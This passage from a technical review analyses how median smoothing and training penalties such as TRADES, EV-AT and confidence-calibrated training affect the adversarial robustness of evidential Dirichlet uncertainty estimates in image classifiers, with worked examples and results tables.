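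Smoothing each Dirichlet parameter separately would be a different method from smoothing the uncertainty score u. Take three noisy copies with parameters (10,1,1), (1,10,1) and (1,1,10). Each has a u of 0.25, so the median u is also 0.25, and the system looks fairly confident although the copies disagree completely about the class. The median of each parameter is 1, which gives (1,1,1) and a u of 1. Differential entropy does not reveal the disagreement either, because it is −2.98 for all three copies. An operator who smooths only the uncertainty score should therefore also check the class vote, which is a three-way tie here.

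### Why a median?

A single copy with an extreme score can move the mean by any amount if the score is unbounded. Dirichlet strength has no upper bound and differential entropy has no lower bound, so both are unbounded in the direction an attacker would push them to create false confidence.

Suppose the model instead produced far more evidence, S = 10,000, for the copy with u = 0.90 in the example. The mean S would jump from about 33 to about 1,143, equivalent to a u below 0.01, so one copy in nine would make the model look almost certain. The median S would only move to the next value in the sorted list, from 33.3 to 37.0, and the median u would fall from 0.30 to 0.27. To push the median u below 0.20, the attacker would have to bring at least five of the nine copies below that value.

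Averaging u would be less risky, because u lies between 0 and 1 and one of nine copies can shift its mean by at most 0.11. The case for the median is therefore strongest for S and differential entropy.

### What noise can and cannot repair

The median removes regions of low u that are thin relative to the noise. In a simplified example, an OOD image and nearly all its neighbours have a u of 0.8, but u drops to 0.05 in a thin flat layer nearby. The attacker moves the image into the middle of this layer, where an unsmoothed model would be confident. A noisy copy stays in the layer only if the noise shifts it across the layer by less than half the layer's width. Once σ exceeds about 0.74 times the width, more than half of the copies fall outside and the median u returns to 0.8. For a layer 0.1 wide, a σ of 0.075 is enough.

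If a flat border with u = 0.8 on one side and 0.05 on the other replaces the layer, more than half of the noise distribution around any input falls on the input's own side, whatever the noise level. The smoothed score therefore switches at the same place as the original score, and an attacker who could cross the border before smoothing can still cross it.

The borders in real networks are neither perfectly flat nor simple layers, but the contrast explains why smoothing helps against some attacks and fails against others. Smoothing can remove thin pockets and round off sharp corners. It cannot move a broad region where the model is wrong farther from an input; that requires changing the model through training. It also does not correct a wrong answer that the model gives with the same confidence all around the attacked image.

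### Choosing the noise level

The protection depends on the ratio between the attack radius r and the noise level σ. Noise spreads the clean image into a cloud of noisy copies, and an attack shifts this cloud by r. If the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original, the model receives mostly the same images with or without the attack, and its scores can't differ much. For Gaussian noise, the overlap is 2(1 − Φ(r/2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An overlap of 80% means one could pair the noisy copies of the clean image with those of the attacked image so that 80% of the pairs are identical.

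The next table works this out for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and attack radii in the L2 norm.

| Noise level σ | σ in brightness levels (of 255) | Typical length of the noise | Overlap at r = 0.1 | Overlap at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 5.5 | 62% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 64 | 13.9 | 84% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 128 | 27.7 | 92% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 255 | 55.4 | 96% | 80% |

At σ = 0.1, the noise is 11 times as long as an attack of radius 0.5, yet the clouds of noisy copies around the clean and attacked inputs hardly overlap. The noise spreads over 3,072 directions, and only its component along the direction of the attack can hide the attack. That component has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the attack shifts the cloud by five standard deviations. The noise may still disrupt such an attack in practice if the perturbation relies on a fragile pattern, but this is not guaranteed.

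At radius 0.5, where the unsmoothed evidential model's ranking on CIFAR-10 was worthless, a large overlap requires noise that makes the image hard to recognise. A network trained on clean photographs has never seen such images, and a good evidential model should respond to unfamiliar images with little evidence. The median u therefore rises for ordinary inputs too, and a threshold chosen for unsmoothed scores rejects too many of them. An operator can choose a new threshold from smoothed scores on clean data, but this does not help if the noise pushes both ID and OOD inputs close to u = 1, because their scores are then almost the same.

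Training on noisy images would make the network more familiar with them but somewhat worsen its performance on clean images. An experiment that Charpentier ran for a different purpose suggests by how much. He pretrained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-100 with and without Gaussian noise, then trained NatPN, a Dirichlet model closely related to PostNet, on top of them. Accuracy was 76.3% without noise, 75.3% with noise of strength 0.1 and 72.5% with noise of strength 0.5. OOD detection based on epistemic uncertainty also fell, from 76.9 to 73.5, though the variation between runs was almost as large as the difference. The noise was added only during pretraining, so performance might fall further in a model trained on it throughout.

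### How many copies?

A small sample can put the median on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Suppose 40% of all possible noisy copies of an input have a u above the threshold, so the exact median is below it and the system should answer. The system wrongly abstains 27% of the time with nine copies, about 2% of the time with 101, and practically never with 1,001. Inputs near the threshold need many more copies. If the share is 49%, even 1,001 copies lead to the wrong decision about a quarter of the time.

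An attacker can exploit this randomness by submitting the same image repeatedly and waiting for a favourable draw. The operator could prevent this by using the same noise patterns every time, but the smoothed model would then be deterministic, and an attacker who knew the patterns could compute its output exactly.

### What happens to the single pass?

Evidential models became popular largely because they need only one pass for each input, and smoothing removes that advantage. Charpentier timed several models on a batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, using one NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. A version of PriorNet, another Dirichlet model, took 62 milliseconds. With five passes each, an ensemble took 362 milliseconds and dropout took 408.

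At the PriorNet speed, smoothing with 100 copies would take about 6.2 seconds for the same batch, and 1,000 copies would take just over a minute. With six or more copies, smoothing is slower than the five-network ensemble, but the operator has only one network to train and store. The delay for a single image can be much shorter than these totals suggest, because the copies do not depend on each other. The card in this test could process 4,096 copies of one image together in about 62 milliseconds. A system that must keep up with a stream of images would still need roughly n times as much computing power.

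The operator could avoid some of this extra computation by smoothing only the inputs that pass the threshold on an ordinary first pass. The copies would then check each confident prediction, including any made confident by an overconfidence attack. Underconfidence attacks would work as before, because the first pass would reject the attacked inputs before smoothing.

How much the loss of the single pass matters depends on what caused the original weakness. Barker and colleagues argue that a model with a single deterministic pass has no second prediction to correct an overconfident error. If they are right, any post-hoc remedy will need several passes, and smoothing should be compared with other methods that use the same number of passes.

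### The results of 2021

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had "a minor effect" on the robustness of Dirichlet models, while median smoothing "significantly increases" it. Charpentier counts more than 138,800 attack settings in their whole study, including those on undefended models. The settings vary in dataset, attack type, attack loss, radius, model and training run.

The abstract states this conclusion for Dirichlet models as a group, without figures. It therefore supports a ranking of the two defences, but does not show how much an evidential classifier in particular gained, or whether the gain made its uncertainty usable under attack. Even a large relative improvement would leave a poor detector if the starting point was as low as the AUROC of 24.6 that the undefended evidential model reached on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

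The AUC-PR for separating right from wrong predictions depends on accuracy. If voting among noisy copies raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to, say, 60%, even an uninformative uncertainty score would have an AUC-PR of 60. A gain on this task is therefore evidence that smoothing protects the uncertainty estimate only to the extent that AUC-PR rises further above accuracy. The test with ID and OOD inputs does not have this problem.

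The advantage over adversarial training still helps explain how the attacks work. Smoothing does not change the network's weights and cannot move a flat border, so any real gain must come from resisting attacks that exploited features small or curved enough for noise to average out. If the gain is real, some failures of undefended Dirichlet models are local defects in the score around an input, which an operator can repair without retraining.

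## Which training penalties keep the evidence stable around each input?

Training can move a broad region of false confidence away from an input, which smoothing cannot do. Most training penalties for this purpose follow one pattern:

loss = L_fit(x, y) + β · D(g(x), g(x′))

L_fit is the usual loss for an input x with label y, and x′ is a slightly perturbed copy of x. g is some output of the network, D measures the distance between its values at x and x′, and β sets the weight of that distance in the loss. Methods differ mainly in which outputs they compare and in whether they pick x′ at random or search for the worst case. All of them need extra computation during training, but the trained model still needs only one pass per input.

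A network can reduce the distance term to zero by giving the same output for every input. Only the fitting loss prevents this, so a very large β harms the classifier.

### Random noise

Noise augmentation adds Gaussian noise to each training image and keeps the label. It has no separate penalty term, but for small noise it comes close to having one. Take a single output f, a squared-error loss and noise δ with standard deviation σ. Expanding f around x gives the average loss over the noise:

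E[(f(x + δ) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) · ∇²f(x)

The last term, which depends on the curvature of f, is small once the network fits its labels. The middle term penalises the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves. Training on slightly noisy images therefore flattens the output around each training image.

This flattening is weak in the direction an attacker would exploit. Suppose an output changes by 1 for every unit of L2 distance in its most sensitive direction. An attack of radius 0.5 can then change it by 0.5. Random noise of the same length is spread over CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions, so it typically changes the output by only 0.5 / √3072, or about 0.009. A squared penalty is therefore about 3,000 times smaller for random noise than for the worst perturbation.

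If the network were linear, a larger β would compensate for the difference. In a real network, the output may also change abruptly within a small region near the image. Random noise rarely lands in such a region, but a gradient search can find it.

### Searching for the worst direction

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used adversarial training to smooth the predicted probabilities of each network in an ensemble. For every training image, they took one FGSM step equal to 1% of the input range and added the loss on the attacked image to the loss on the clean one, using the original label for both. They write that smoothing along every combination of positive and negative pixel changes would be ideal, but there are far too many combinations. The FGSM direction takes little computation to find and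 is a useful substitute because the loss is likely to rise along it.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared adversarial training using FGSM signs with training using random signs. The FGSM signs worked better on MNIST. On SVHN, adversarial training helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. They concluded that adversarial training is not strictly necessary in all cases.

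Their loss compares the attacked output with the label. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues had introduced shortly before, compares it with the clean output instead. The perturbed image x′ is the one within the permitted radius that maximises

KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) )

where p(·|x) are the predicted class probabilities. Because this distance does not involve the label, the method also works on unlabelled images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention it as a possible addition to deep ensembles but did not use it in theirs.

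Unlike an ordinary label attack, a search that maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs has to start from a randomly displaced copy of the image. At x′ = x the distance is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is also zero.

TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, applies the same distance to labelled data. In the notation of Sournac and colleagues, its loss is

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

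where CE is the cross-entropy and x′ maximises the KL term. They set β to 6 for TRADES in their own experiments. Standard adversarial training has no loss on clean images and minimises only the cross-entropy on attacked ones. By separating the two aims, TRADES lets the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up for stability.

On an evidential model, a penalty on class probabilities would entirely miss an attack that inflates all the parameters in proportion.

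### Consistency across noisy copies

A training penalty can also prepare a network for smoothing, which works best when the noisy copies of an image already give similar outputs. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, designed one for randomised smoothing, where the noisy copies vote on the class. Their loss is

L = E_δ[ CE(F(x + δ), y) + λ · CE(F(x + δ), F̂(x)) ]

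Here F gives the class probabilities for one noisy copy, and F̂(x) is their average over the noise. The first term is noise augmentation. The second penalises disagreement between each copy's probabilities and the average. The vote among the copies is hardest to overturn when they all give the same output.

An earlier method, stability training, compares each noisy copy with the clean image and fits the label only on the clean image. Jeong and Shin argue that this restricts the network needlessly because it has to do well on both clean and noisy images. In their experiments, comparing the noisy copies with their average gave significantly better robustness.

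The method also takes little compute, because it needs only two noisy copies of each training image and doesn't compute attacks. One of the resulting CIFAR-10 models was more robust than those from the other methods tested, and it trained 2.7 times as fast. Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv, which trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, raised the average certified radius by about 2%, from 0.785 to 0.799.

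In an evidential model, such a penalty could detect when noisy copies of an input disagree about the class, which a median of u can miss. Copies with parameters (10,1,1), (1,10,1) and (1,1,10) all have the same u, but their consistency term is 1.72, compared with 0.57 if all three were (10,1,1). Jeong and Shin studied ordinary classifiers and measured the stability of the predicted class, so their results do not show how much such training would stabilise a median of u or S.

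### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues apply the TRADES pattern to the Dirichlet parameters themselves. Their method, Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), compares the logarithms of the parameters, η = ln α, at the clean and attacked images:

L = L_EV(α, y) + β · L_REA(η, η′)

L_EV is the evidential loss on the clean image. It consists of the negative log-likelihood, −ln(α_y / S), and the usual penalty on evidence for wrong classes, with weight λ. L_REA, which they call robust evidence alignment, is the distance D(η, η′). For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

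1. Compute η for the clean images.
2. Displace each image randomly within the attack radius, then take several PGD steps that increase D(η, η′).
3. Compute D for the resulting images and update the weights to reduce the whole loss.

The attack in step 2 searches for the change that most distorts the log-parameters, whether or not the predicted class flips. It does not use the label. The update in step 3 then reduces that distortion. Unlike penalties designed to raise uncertainty on attacked inputs, this one uses the evidence at the clean image as its target.

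For the distance D, Sournac and colleagues used Improved KL (IKL), a modified KL divergence from 2024. They set β to 20 and trained for 200 epochs. An epoch of EV-AT on CIFAR-10 took 363 seconds, compared with 354 for IKL-AT, which applies the same distance to an ordinary classifier, so the evidential part added less than 3% to the training time. In their CIFAR-10 benchmark, EV-AT had better average accuracy and uncertainty ranking than six other training methods.

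### Why take the logarithm?

A change of 8 in a Dirichlet parameter can be large or negligible, depending on the parameter's size. The logarithm accounts for this because it measures relative change. The table compares three ways of measuring the same four changes.

| Change in the parameters | Largest change in α | KL between class probabilities | Largest change in ln α |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,1,1) to (2,1,1) | 8 | 0.24 | 1.61 |
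| (1000,1,1) to (992,1,1) | 8 | nearly 0 | 0.008 |
| (10,1,1) to (100,10,10) | 90 | 0 | 2.30 |
| (10,1,1) to (1,10,1) | 9 | 1.73 | 2.30 |

The first two changes are equally large in α, although the first removes most of the evidence and the second makes no practical difference. A penalty on distance in α would therefore act mostly on inputs with a lot of evidence. The KL divergence between class probabilities ranks the first two changes correctly but does not detect the tenfold increase in evidence. The largest change in ln α gives a sensible value in all four rows.

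Sournac and colleagues add that the softmax of η equals the vector of mean class probabilities. The log-parameters therefore act like the raw outputs (logits) of an ordinary classifier, and distances designed for logits can be applied to them unchanged.

That convenience may defeat part of the penalty's purpose. A KL divergence designed for logits first puts them through the softmax. Applied to η, it compares only the mean probabilities, as in the third column of the table, and ignores any factor common to all parameters. If IKL depends only on differences between logits, it ignores that factor too, and would not directly prevent an attack from scaling up all the parameters in proportion, even though it acts on their logarithms. The L2 distance between η and η′ does penalise such a change.

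### What would a limit on the drift guarantee?

Lemma 1 of Sournac and colleagues links the drift in the log-parameters to the quantities an operator uses. Suppose that an attack changes no log-parameter by more than ρ. Then, for every class c:

- e^(−ρ) ≤ α′_c / α_c ≤ e^ρ
- e^(−ρ) ≤ S′ / S ≤ e^ρ
- e^(−2ρ) ≤ p̂′_c / p̂_c ≤ e^(2ρ)

The first line restates the assumption without logarithms. The second follows because S is the sum of the parameters, so if each parameter changes by a factor within this range, S does too. The third has a doubled exponent because p̂_c is α_c divided by S, and the attack might raise one while lowering the other.

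For a drift of at most 0.2, each parameter and S stay within factors of 0.82 and 1.22 of their clean values, and each class probability stays within factors of 0.67 and 1.49. An input with parameters (10,1,1) has a u of 0.25, which could range only from 0.20 to 0.31. Under the lemma, the probability of its first class could fall from 0.83 to 0.56. Calculating the range directly gives tighter limits of 0.77 to 0.86, because the other two parameters can grow by at most 22% each.

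The lemma also shows that the predicted class cannot change if the largest parameter is more than e^(2ρ) times the second largest, because the largest can shrink by at most a factor of e^ρ and the second largest can grow by at most the same factor. With ρ = 0.2, this threshold is about 1.49, so the prediction for (10,1,1) cannot change, but (5,4,1) could become roughly (4.1,4.9,1).

Sournac and colleagues apply the same argument to abstention, with the entropy of the mean probabilities as the uncertainty score. If the clean score is farther from the threshold than the attack can move it, the attack cannot change the decision. For Dirichlet parameters (10,1,1) and a drift of 0.2, the entropy can rise from 0.57 to at most 0.70, so a system that accepts scores below 0.8 would still accept the attacked image.

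All of this depends on knowing ρ, but training with EV-AT does not prove such a bound on the drift for any input. PGD finds one harmful perturbation, and the drift it causes is only a lower bound on the worst drift, whereas the lemma needs an upper bound. Training also lowers an average over the training images, so a particular test image may have a much larger drift. Finally, training lowers IKL, whereas ρ bounds the largest change in any log-parameter.

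### Which parts of EV-AT matter?

Sournac and colleagues changed one component at a time on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-34-10 network and AugMix, which blends altered versions of each training image. They tested each model with AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. In the table, AUGRC is multiplied by 100 and averaged over clean and attacked images, and lower is better. AUROC, also out of 100, measures how well uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions under attack.

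| Version | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | AUGRC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV-AT as proposed | 86.88 | 56.15 | 6.67 | 95.93 |
| L2 distance instead of IKL | 84.73 | 54.89 | 7.64 | 94.06 |
| KL distance instead of IKL | 85.67 | 55.54 | 7.60 | 93.26 |
| α compared instead of ln α | 81.70 | 52.95 | 10.26 | 86.51 |
| Mean probabilities compared | 91.66 | 37.63 | 10.43 | 99.25 |
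| Training attack maximises cross-entropy | 87.62 | 54.89 | 6.38 | 98.40 |
| Cross-entropy as the clean loss | 83.89 | 55.23 | 7.88 | 93.06 |
| No weight perturbation | 86.95 | 49.97 | 8.21 | 95.11 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 39.25 | 0.96 | 37.67 | 90.56 |

IKL is the best of the three distances on every measure in the table. Part of its lower AUGRC comes from higher accuracy, since even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of half the squared error rate. On attacked images alone, AUGRC falls from 11.55 with KL to 10.62 with IKL. Higher accuracy explains about 0.27 of this drop, and better ranking explains the rest, roughly two thirds. The L2 distance, the only one of the three that certainly penalises a proportional change in all parameters, has the worst average accuracy and AUGRC. But the ablation measures accuracy and ranking, so it gives little evidence about how steady S is under attack.

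Comparing mean probabilities instead of ln α raised clean accuracy by nearly five points and cut attacked accuracy by almost nineteen, as one would expect from a penalty that is too weak. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the same β may penalise changes in them less than changes in log-parameters. Unless β was tuned separately for each version, the comparison mixes the effect of the logarithm with the effect of scale.

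The training attack may not need to target the evidence. When it maximised ordinary cross-entropy instead, AUGRC improved from 6.67 to 6.38, but accuracy under attack fell by 1.3 points. Sournac and colleagues prefer IKL as a balance between the two measures. The AUGRC difference is probably not due to chance, because the standard deviation across three runs of the full method was only 0.07. The simpler cross-entropy attack may therefore be better for a system whose main purpose is to rank its own errors. However, all these tests used a label attack, and an attack aimed at the evidence might favour the version trained with evidence attacks.

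Adversarial weight perturbation, which temporarily shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training, contributes more than the choice among the three distances. Without it, AUGRC rises to 8.21. The technique dates from 2020 and does not involve evidence, so part of EV-AT's performance comes from a component that any method could use.

Sournac and colleagues conclude from the last row, where β = 0, that the alignment term is essential. Without that term, an attacked accuracy of 0.96% is unsurprising, but the clean accuracy of 39.25% is surprisingly low. Evidential models that Pandey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks reached about 95% with three of their four activation functions. The β = 0 run evidently failed to learn the ordinary task, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the benefit of alignment. A separate test of different values of β is more informative.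 Both attacked accuracy and AUGRC improved up to a moderate weight and then got worse.

### The penalty on wrong-class evidence

Adversarial training can interfere with the penalty in the evidential loss that discourages evidence for wrong classes. Attacks create many misclassified examples, and the penalty pushes these towards zero evidence. Pandey and colleagues proved that the network learns nothing from examples with zero evidence.

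The gradient shows how severe the effect can be. With an exponential activation and the likelihood loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's raw output o_y is

(1/S − 1/α_y)(α_y − 1)

If there are 100 classes, each with evidence of 0.01, then α_y is 1.01, S is 101 and the derivative is about −0.0098. A softmax classifier with equal outputs for all classes would have a derivative of −0.99, about 100 times as large. The wrong-class penalty cannot make up for this, because it never raises the evidence for the correct class.

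Pandey and colleagues trained evidential models on CIFAR-100 using FGSM attacks with ε = 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. They tried penalty weights of 0.1 and 1.0, where 1.0 is the full weight in the original 2018 method. They report that adversarial training is sensitive to this weight, and that the models had difficulty learning from all the training examples and did poorly on attacked test images.

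Performance became "decent" when they added a term that encourages evidence for the correct class:

L_cor = −(K/S) · o_y, applied only when o_y is negative

They treat K/S as a fixed weight when computing the gradient. In the 100-class example, this term contributes a derivative of −0.99, so the training signal is again as strong as in a softmax classifier. K/S shrinks as evidence accumulates, and the term switches off once o_y is positive.

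The full penalty weight can reduce accuracy even without adversarial training. In a calibration test on clean CIFAR-100 images, a model with a weight of 1.0 reached only 34.3% accuracy, compared with about 70% when the extra term was included. Some of the failure under adversarial training may therefore be a general failure to learn that attacks make worse. The experiment also used only a one-step attack, so it does not show whether the extra term would help against PGD.

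Removing the penalty doesn't work well either. Pandey and colleagues trained models on clean images and then attacked them. They found that without the penalty, u stayed low as the attack grew stronger. A larger penalty raised u on attacked images but reduced accuracy.

Sournac and colleagues found a similar trade-off in EV-AT. A higher λ improved uncertainty estimates on clean and corrupted images, but accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at intermediate values. They set the maximum λ to 0.1, a tenth of the 2018 weight, and applied the penalty only to clean images. These choices may make the method less prone to the problem.

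The alignment term does not prevent a loss of evidence, because a model with no evidence at either x or x′ has no drift. Both penalties are then at their minimum, so only the fitting loss increases the evidence, and its gradient is weakest when the evidence is zero.

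## Should uncertainty stay the same or rise on an attacked input?

EV-AT trains a model to assign an attacked image the same evidence as the clean one, while other defences train it to become uncertain on attacked inputs. Kopetzki and colleagues argue for stability, using human vision as the standard. A small perturbation doesn't change how a person classifies an image, and they think the same should be true of a model. They also expect the model to keep distinguishing ID from OOD inputs when an attacker perturbs either kind, which requires its uncertainty to stay roughly the same.

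Malinin and Gales (2018) make the case for detection in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They assume that natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation usually moves an image off this manifold, where the borders between classes also extend and may be much easier to reach. The attacked image is then a kind of OOD input, and a model that was uncertain everywhere off the manifold would detect it. They note that a perturbation may instead lead to another natural image that the model misclassifies, which could not be detected this way because it is still on the manifold.

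If every perturbation raises uncertainty, an underconfidence attack always works, but if uncertainty never changes, the operator gets no warning when a perturbation changes the predicted label.

The aims also need different tests. Kopetzki and colleagues ran a detection test in which a model scores higher if it is more uncertain on attacked images, which fits poorly with their own argument for stability. A model with perfectly stable uncertainty would score no better than chance, even if it classified every attacked image correctly. For someone who wants stable uncertainty, the evidential model's problem is therefore its loss of accuracy under attack, not its low detection score.

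### Why one penalty cannot serve both aims

If a clean image has Dirichlet parameters (10,1,1), a stability penalty gives an attacked copy at distance r the same target, with an uncertainty u of 0.25. A detection penalty might instead have the target (2,1,1), with a u of 0.75. If both penalties measure squared distance in ln α and have equal weight, their sum is lowest when the copy's first parameter is √(10 × 2), or about 4.5, which gives a u of 0.46. This is nearly twice the clean value, so the estimate is not stable, but an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would still accept the image. Changing the weights only moves the compromise closer to one target and farther from the other.

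A designer can avoid the conflict by setting different targets for different perturbation sizes, for example stable evidence up to 2/255 and low evidence from 8/255. But the attacker chooses the size, and if a change of 2/255 is enough to flip the label, the stability target gives no protection against a confident error.

### Raising uncertainty only for errors

Selective classification suggests that uncertainty should instead stay low while the predicted label is right and rise when it becomes wrong. An attack that changes (10,1,1) to (9,2,1) should then not affect the decision to answer, while one that would otherwise produce (1,10,1) should leave the model with little evidence.

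The 2018 penalty on wrong-class evidence already works this way if applied to attacked training images, but this can stop the network from learning, as the previous section described.

No network can achieve this aim exactly. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so the uncertainty u cannot jump from low to high where the label flips. The model must either reject some correct predictions just before the decision boundary or accept some wrong ones just after it.

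### Prior networks trained on attacked images

In 2019, Malinin and Gales, in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, used attacked images in place of the OOD examples on which prior networks normally train. They did not ask for a flat distribution on these images. The target still favours the correct class, but with far less evidence:

| Training image | Parameter of the correct class | Each other parameter | S with ten classes | Mean probability of the correct class |
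|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 101 | 1 | 110 | 0.92 |
| Attacked | 2 | 1 | 11 | 0.18 |

A network that reached this target would classify the attacked image correctly and still flag it.

The loss is the KL divergence from the network's distribution to the target, while earlier prior networks used the opposite direction. The direction matters when classes overlap. Suppose two of three classes are equally likely for an input, so the target's parameters are (101,1,1) half the time and (1,101,1) the other half. With the earlier direction, the network's distribution spreads out to cover both peaks and loses evidence. This loss instead averages the parameters to give (51,51,1), which is strong evidence for an even split between the two classes.

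The same averaging applies when the network cannot tell a clean image from its attacked copy. Malinin and Gales note that very small perturbations therefore get a target between the two extremes. On CIFAR-10, they weighted the loss on attacked images 30 times as heavily as the loss on clean ones. If the two images were indistinguishable, the correct class's target would be (101 + 30 × 2) / 31, or about 5.2. With ten classes, the clean image would then have a u of 0.70 instead of 0.09, so a detection target can greatly reduce the evidence on clean images.

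For each batch of training images, the procedure was:

1. Choose a random wrong class for every image, and a random perturbation size from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels.
2. Take one FGSM step towards a confident prediction of the wrong class.
3. Update the network on the clean images and the attacked copies, each with its own target.

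The test attacks were stronger than those used in training. They used PGD with momentum for up to 1,000 steps, with an L-infinity limit of 30 brightness levels, nearly four times the 8/255 radius that Sournac and colleagues allow. The attacker tried to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes, which changes the label but leaves the entropy of the mean probabilities unchanged.

Malinin and Gales counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction and escaped detection. Their joint success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, measured at the detection threshold where that share equals the share of clean images rejected. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.25 for the prior network after 1,000 attack steps. It was 0.5, the maximum, for an undefended network, an adversarially trained network and dropout versions of both. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.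 Attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the prior network failed entirely on both datasets.

A rate of 0.25 is an improvement, but the detector is still hardly usable, because it would reject a quarter of all clean images and let a quarter of the attacks succeed. Malinin and Gales claim only that attacks need more computation, and they tested only L-infinity attacks.

The attack also did not directly target the detector's score, which was mutual information. This is the entropy of the mean probabilities minus the average entropy of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and it depends on both S and the class proportions. Malinin and Gales tried swapping the Dirichlet parameters, which would have preserved mutual information, but found this attack harder to optimise and less effective, though a better optimiser might make it more effective.

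The poor PriorNet results of 2020 do not show whether this defence works. Kopetzki and colleagues used the reverse-KL loss, but the OOD training data for their CIFAR-10 model were CIFAR-100 photographs rather than attacked images.

### Labels that soften with distance

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained ordinary softmax classifiers with a target that depends on the size of the perturbation. They argue that standard adversarial training teaches a classifier to predict confidently throughout the attack radius, and that this confidence does not extend sensibly beyond it. In their view, low confidence does extend sensibly, because a uniform prediction is reasonable for any unfamiliar image.

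Their target for an attacked image with perturbation δ is

λ(δ) · (the true label) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (equal probability for all classes)

where λ(δ) = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^ρ within the training radius ε and zero beyond it. They set ρ to 10 in their experiments, which makes the label soften very quickly. With ten classes, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.41 at a tenth of the radius and to 0.10, complete uncertainty, at half of it. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.03, so changing every pixel value by a single brightness level already lowers the target to 0.32. The method makes a concession to stability at tiny distances, but in practice it is a detection method.

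Half of the images in each training batch were attacked with 40 PGD steps that maximise the confidence in any wrong class. A step was kept only if it raised that confidence, and otherwise the step size was reduced. The other images stayed clean and kept their normal labels.

A two-point example shows one advantage of Stutz and colleagues' method over standard adversarial training. Suppose the data consists of one image at 0 that belongs to class 2 and one at ε that belongs to class 1. Standard adversarial training moves the first image to ε but keeps its label, which contradicts the label of the clean image there. Stutz and colleagues prove that the best classifier under this loss misclassifies the less common image. Their method gives the moved image a uniform label, which favours neither class, so the clean label determines the prediction and the error is zero. A penalty that holds evidence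 constant over the distance ε has the same problem as standard adversarial training, since it pushes the model towards equal outputs on two images of different classes. Whether this matters in practice depends on how close together images of different classes lie.

For testing, they set the confidence threshold so that the model rejected at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly. They then ran seven kinds of attack, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and kept the most confident error for each image. The table gives the percentage of images for which an attack produced a wrong prediction that passed the threshold, excluding images with no accepted version. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and L0 counts the changed pixels.

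| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | L-infinity 0.03 | L-infinity 0.06 | L2, 2 | L1, 24 | L0, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.7 |
| Adversarial, half of each batch | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| TRADES | 13.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 36.9 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 |

The three defended models were trained only on L-infinity attacks of radius 0.03. Confidence-calibrated training had the lowest error without an attack and under the unfamiliar L2, L1 and L0 attacks, as Stutz and colleagues had predicted. It did worse than TRADES at the training radius, although the TRADES network had about ten times as many weights. Its error of 68.4% there means that it had not learned to be uncertain on most of the attacked images it was supposed to flag.

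The results on SVHN were better. Under the attack used in training, the confidence-calibrated model made errors on 39.1% of images, compared with 56.0% for adversarial training. A fair test of the confidence-calibrated model needs more than one attack run. The best single run produced errors on only 23.6% of images, missing a large share of the model's failures. For adversarial training, a single run reached 52.1%, close to the full 56.0%.

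This measure is close to selective classification because it counts only wrong answers that the operator would accept. It does not count correct predictions that the model rejects under attack, so it cannot show how easily an attacker could make the system useless.

### Labels that soften for fragile images

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question indirectly, without training on attacked images. Qin and colleagues measured how far an attack had to move each clean image, in the L2 norm, to change its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks were more overconfident on images that needed only a small change, except for the most fragile ImageNet images.

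Their method, adaptive label smoothing, sorts the training images into ten groups by this distance and gives each group its own soft label. After each epoch, it compares the average confidence c with the accuracy a on validation images of similar robustness, and changes the target probability q of the correct class:

q ← q − η(c − a)

where η sets the size of the change. If the confidence is 0.95, the accuracy 0.85 and η 0.1, the target drops by 0.01. Fragile images therefore end up with softer labels.

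The method reduced calibration error from 2.49% to 0.64% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 6.11% to 2.27% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blur, noise and similar damage, the error fell from 16.7% to 6.4%, about the same as for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 0.885, compared with 0.832 for standard label smoothing.

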